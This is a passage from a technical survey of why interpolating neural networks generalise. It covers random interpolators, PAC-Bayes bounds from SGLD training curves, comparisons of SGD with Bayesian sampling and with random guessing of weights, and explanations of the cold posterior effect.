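The small-teacher theorems are also consistent with the rarity result. Chen and El Alaoui point out that the theorem of Harel and colleagues requires n to exceed the fourth power of the teacher's number of units, which is roughly the square of its number of weights. The teacher therefore has far fewer weights than there are examples, though the student may have more. In the linear problem, the teacher and student both have d weights, and with α below 1 there are too few examples to determine either.

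### One interpolator and the average of many

A typical interpolator may predict badly because the set of interpolators contains little information about the teacher, or because a single random draw loses most of the information in the set. Chen and El Alaoui's equations for the typical overlap let us decide between these explanations when α is small. The following derivation is not in their paper.

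For two Gaussian classes and interpolators that only have to classify every example correctly (zero margin), the equations are

R/√(1 − R²) = α√(λ(1 − r)) × E[A(t)]

r/(1 − r) = α × E[A(t)²]

R is the overlap between an interpolator and the teacher. The second unknown, called r here, is the overlap between two interpolators after removing their components along the teacher and rescaling each remainder to length 1. A(t) is the standard Gaussian density at t divided by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The random variable t depends on R and r and goes to zero as they do.

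When α is small, R and r are small too, so A(t) is close to A(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The equations then give

R ≈ α√(2λ/π) and r ≈ 2α/π

The ordinary overlap q between two interpolators also includes their shared component along the teacher:

q = R² + (1 − R²)r

Since R² is only of order α², q is also about 2α/π. As with the majority vote of sign perceptrons, the average of many interpolators has overlap R/√q with the teacher, which here is

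R/√q ≈ √(αλ)

The Bayes-optimal direction for this model has overlap √(αλ/(1 + αλ)), which is also √(αλ) to leading order. A single interpolator has an overlap of order α, but the average of many has an overlap of order √α and is nearly optimal, so the interpolators together contain almost all the available information about the teacher.

The table gives solutions of the full equations for λ = 9 and α = 0.01 (such as 30 examples in 3,000 dimensions), assuming this α is small enough for the theorem to apply.

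| Student | Overlap with teacher | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One random interpolator | 0.023 | 47.3% |
| One draw from the matched posterior | 0.083 | 40.2% |
| Average of many interpolators | 0.287 | 19.5% |
| Bayes-optimal direction | 0.287 | 19.4% |

A single draw from the matched posterior also predicts badly, even though it need not fit every example, so the high error comes mainly from relying on one random draw rather than from interpolation. For d = 3,000, the large-deviation formula implies that only about one interpolator in 10⁵⁰ has an overlap of at least 0.287.

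An algorithm can nevertheless find a much better interpolator without searching. Nearly all of a random interpolator's length lies in directions perpendicular to every training input, and removing this component leaves every training output unchanged. The remaining component has only about a fraction α of the squared length but nearly the same inner product with the teacher, so the overlap rises from about 0.8α√λ to about 0.8√(αλ). Gradient descent that starts from zero never acquires the perpendicular component, because each update is a weighted sum of training inputs.

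## Measurements on trained networks and real data

For photographs, nobody knows how much prior mass lies on or near the target function, and there is no teacher to compare the student with. Researchers can still measure how the training error changes with temperature and compare the networks that ordinary training produces with random draws from a posterior.

### A bound from training errors

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the error of a student drawn from a posterior. The learner chooses a prior before seeing the data. After training, each student w has a penalty that measures how much the data have raised its probability density:

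A = ln(posterior density of w / prior density of w)

If N students are equally likely at first and the learner settles on one of them, A is ln N, the penalty in the classical bound for a finite class. If the posterior stays spread over many students, A is smaller. The bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters, so it can be useful for an overparameterised network.

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, applied such a bound to the Gibbs posterior. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and the student drawn has zero training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on a new example is then at most

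2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n

The Gibbs posterior is a natural choice here because, as Wang and Yang explain, it gives the best trade-off between fit and penalty. It minimises β times the average total training loss plus the average of A.

The penalty looks hard to compute because the posterior density contains Z. However, ln Z is zero at β = 0, so integrating its derivative, which is minus the average total training loss, gives

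−ln Z = ∫₀^β L̄(γ) dγ

where L̄(γ) is the average total training loss of students drawn at inverse temperature γ. The posterior density of w is its prior density times exp(−βL(w))/Z, where L(w) is its own total training loss, so

A = ∫₀^β (L̄(γ) − L(w)) dγ

For an interpolator, A is the whole area under the curve of training loss against γ. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training loss. If the curve falls quickly, the area is small and the bound is good.

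An invented example shows how this separates true from random labels. Suppose the average training error is ½e^(−γ/c), with c = 0.1 for true labels and c = 1.4 for random ones. At β = 10 both errors are below 0.1%, so the training error at that temperature hardly distinguishes the two cases. The areas are 0.05n and 0.7n, and the difference comes entirely from the errors at higher temperatures. With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 11% for the true labels and a useless 141% for the random ones.

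The simplest form of a 2026 bound by Harel and colleagues replaces this area with a rectangle of width β and height L̄(0), the loss of an untrained network. That loss is equally high for true and random labels, so the rectangle is the same for both, and the bound becomes useless once β exceeds about 1. If the loss is the number of training errors, the original area tends to ln(1/Vₙ) as β → ∞, which is the quantity used in the volume argument for Gibbs learners.

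### Results on digits, photographs and house numbers

Maurer and colleagues tested the idea mainly with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Like ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGLD computes each step from a small random batch of examples, but it adds noise so that it samples approximately from the Gibbs posterior. In one experiment, a network with 400,000 parameters learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 2,000 MNIST images. The training error fell at much smaller β with true labels than with random labels.

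A larger experiment with 8,000 images and two hidden layers gives a sense of the scale. With true labels, the training error fell from 50% at β = 0 to 17% at β ≈ 0.06 and 10% at β ≈ 0.13. With random labels, it came down to about 10% only by β = 8. (Maurer and colleagues multiply β by the average loss instead of the total, so their values are n times larger.)

The table gives results for 8,000 training images. The CIFAR10 task was to distinguish animals from vehicles. LeNet-5 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, and the others are fully connected.

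| Images and network | Bound at β ≈ 0.13 | Bound at β = 8 | Test error at β = 8 | Test error of SGD | Calibration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | 17.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.77 |
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers | 23.5% | 13.1% | 5.5% | 3.6% | 0.26 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR10, 2 hidden layers | 29.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% | 14.2% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR10, 3 hidden layers | 36.4% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 0.24 |
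| CIFAR10, VGG-16 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 0.18 |

Every bound is above the corresponding test error. For both data sets, the bound at β ≈ 0.13 also ranks the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 8, so high-temperature training errors predict which network generalises best. Maurer and colleagues found the same behaviour on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

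These bounds depend on the factor in the last column. A rigorous bound would have to include the error SGLD makes in approximating the Gibbs posterior, and keeping that error small would require step sizes of around 10⁻⁷, whereas the experiments used 0.01 or 0.005. Maurer and colleagues therefore repeated each run with random labels, for which the true error is known to be 50%. They found the smallest factor by which they could multiply the random-label area and still get a bound of at least 50% at every temperature, then multiplied the true-label area by the same factor.

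The calibration assumes that the sampler distorts both areas in the same proportion. The only theoretical support for this is a sketched argument for linear regression at low temperature. The calibration factor is stable across random seeds (0.75 ± 0.02 for the first network) but varies widely between architectures. It is small for the convolutional networks partly because they fitted random labels poorly, so even a small penalty raised their random-label bound to 50%. Without calibration, the LeNet-5 bound could be as high as about 37%, rather than 3.8%. The calibrated numbers therefore predict the test error successfully, but they are not guaranteed bounds on it.

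The bounds were also much looser on the full ten-digit MNIST task. They were 24.7% for a fully connected network and 20.3% for a convolutional one, while the test errors were 3.4% and 1.8%. These bounds were still lower than the best of the other bounds in the comparison, 31.6% and 21.7%, which came from networks trained specifically to have good bounds.

Nobody knows how close the samplers came to equilibrium. Maurer and colleagues had no sufficient test for convergence, so they stopped each run when a slowly moving average of the training loss no longer fell. They did prove a bound for a sampler that starts from the prior and stops early. Let λ be the share of the initial relative entropy (the average log-ratio of two densities) between the sampler's distribution and the Gibbs posterior that still remains. The average penalty is then at most

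λ × rectangle + (1 − λ) × area

A sampler halfway to equilibrium by this measure has a bound halfway between the useless and informative bounds. In a real network, however, λ is unknown.

### Does ordinary training sample from a posterior?

Most practitioners train with SGD or a variant, without adding noise. SGD is already noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, and several researchers have asked whether this noise makes it a sampler. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the resulting distribution approximates the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction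 and did not change during training, but neither condition is guaranteed in a real network.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) resembles Bayesian sampling by comparing predictions instead of weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped when the training error reached zero. They did this a million times from random starting weights and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the posterior of the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network.

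There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images, yet the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability for both SGD and the posterior. The labellings that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average errors were also close, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks, film reviews and other optimisers. They concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, and that the choice of optimiser has a secondary effect.

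The agreement is less surprising than it might seem from the figure of 10³⁰. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. If a classifier has a 2% chance of error on each image, it labels all 100 correctly 13% of the time. Any two accurate learners therefore have the same most probable labelling, the fully correct one, and they share many others if they tend to mislabel the same images.

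But the comparison can still detect differences. The neural tangent kernel, an approximation to gradient descent in infinitely wide networks, had an average error of 1.69%, between the other two, but its labellings accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

A more serious limitation is that the infinitely wide network cannot learn features. The experiment therefore shows only that trained networks resemble a Bayesian kernel method on easy tasks, not that they sample from their own posterior. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when they sampled finite-width networks.

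### Networks found by guessing

Random guessing samples exactly from the posterior of a finite network. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeated this until a network classified all the training examples correctly. This "guess and check" procedure is a Gibbs learner at β → ∞.

The method works only for tiny training sets, because a random labelling has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching 32 two-class labels. Chiang and colleagues used 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10, and a version of LeNet with more than 10,000 weights. This network could fit the training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

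The guessed networks nevertheless reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, according to which networks that generalise well occupy most of the volume of weight space where the training loss is low. However, they compared only networks with similar training losses after normalising the weights. Chiang acknowledged in a talk that, without this matching by loss, SGD would do much better, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

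Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, which is that Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, much larger than usual. The outputs are then so large that the gradients almost vanish once every example is classified correctly, and training effectively stops early. The size of the weights does not affect guessing, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without bias terms does not change its classifications.

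Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard starting scale, SGD rose to 96.3%. Further training with SGD improved almost all of the guessed networks, although they already fitted every training example.

They then varied the architecture, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network:

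- Wider networks generalised better after SGD but not after guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. The probability that a guess fits the data did not change with width either.
- Deeper networks generalised worse after guessing, and after SGD they did no better or also got worse. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance.

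Theorems on random interpolators only partly explain this pattern. Madhow and Wang's bound increases with both the width and the depth of the student, but only depth was harmful here. Depth may well help when there are more data, so Peleg and Hein do not claim that it is harmful in general.

The architecture matters more than the loss function. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that guessing weights at random still works with a squared loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. For guessing to work, random weights therefore have to produce simple functions that suit the task, as well as reach low training loss.

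### Beyond 32 examples

Later studies used methods from molecular simulation to reach larger training sets. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of its examples, typical networks with a low training loss generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

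Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the size of the training set explains the conflict with Peleg and Hein. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights of ±1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures with ten classes. Guessing is hopeless for 600 examples from ten classes, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It changes a few weights at a time and accepts a move from one combination of training and test accuracy to another with probability

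min(1, g(old)/g(new))

where g is the current estimate of the number of networks with that combination. After each step, the algorithm raises g for the combination it is in. The walk is thereby pushed towards rare combinations until it visits all of them about equally often, and g then gives their relative numbers. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

The table compares typical interpolators with networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, for the smallest architecture. The figures are test accuracies.

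| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The accuracy gap narrows from about 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes more important as the amount of data grows.

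The errors show a less clear trend. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two architectures, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three. The results therefore do not establish that the advantage of training vanishes with enough data.

Pakman and colleagues also found that the test accuracies of interpolators clustered more tightly as the training set grew. In five of six comparisons, doubling the width of the fully connected layer raised the typical accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points, whereas Peleg and Hein had found that width had almost no effect on guessed networks.

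These comparisons all use single random networks. For two classes and a matched posterior, a majority vote over the posterior can have as little as half the error of a single network drawn from it. So even if a random network has twice the error of a trained one, the posterior may contain just as much information about the task.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines a different version of the volume hypothesis, in which the networks that gradient descent finds depend mainly on the loss and the volume of the neighbourhood around each network. A minimum that is twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports experiments in which training on incorrect labels led to minima with much smaller volumes. It also points out that gradient descent need not end in the flattest minima,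 because many small ones can have a larger total volume.

### Cold posteriors

When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, Bayes' rule requires β = 1. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that image and text classifiers often predict better with β above 1, even when predictions are averaged over many posterior samples. This is called the cold posterior effect. They raised both the prior and the likelihood to the power β, which for a Gaussian prior on the weights divides the prior variance by β.

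In a matched problem, no value of β gives a better expected log-likelihood on new data than β = 1. If another value does better, the model is mismatched or the sampler has not reached the posterior. The Nishimori check also works without a teacher. A label sampled from one posterior draw should agree with the true label of a new image as often as it agrees with a label sampled from another draw. A discrepancy would reveal a problem but not its cause.

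SGD corresponds to very large β, but its lower errors in the experiments of Maurer and colleagues are not evidence of this effect, because the SGLD figures are average errors of single draws. Sharpening a posterior can improve single draws without improving the average of the draws, as the example with two Gaussian classes showed.

One explanation is that the likelihood is wrong because it ignores how people selected the data. Laurence Aitchison argued in 2021 that data sets such as CIFAR10 contain mostly images with unambiguous labels. Suppose an image enters the data set only if three independent annotators agree. If each chooses a given label with probability p, the image enters with that label with probability p³. The correct log-likelihood is then three times the usual one, which is equivalent to setting β = 3.

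Data augmentation, which trains the network on shifted or mirrored copies of each image, also distorts the likelihood. The usual procedure averages the log-probability of the label over the copies. If a network gives the two possible labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one copy and 0.5 and 0.5 for another, averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives 0.67 and 0.22. These add up to 0.89, so they are not a probability distribution over the labels.

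In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether data augmentation explains the cold posterior effect, using very long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on 512 specialised processors. Without augmentation they found little sign of the effect, and averaging over the posterior at β = 1 gave better predictions than ordinary training. This is the strongest evidence that augmentation causes much of the effect, but it comes from a few fairly small networks. The chains mixed better in their predictions than in their weights, so they may have missed parts of the posterior.

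A third possible explanation for the cold posterior effect is a poor prior. Wenzel and colleagues found that a typical residual network drawn from a standard Gaussian prior assigns most images to the same few classes. A larger β gives the data more influence relative to such a prior. Fortuin and colleagues tried priors modelled on the weights of trained networks. These reduced the effect in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in residual networks, so the prior cannot be the whole explanation.

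Removing the effect would not prove that a network is Bayes-optimal. Even if β = 1 gave the best predictions for a given architecture and prior, another model could do better, and nobody knows the lowest possible error for photographs.
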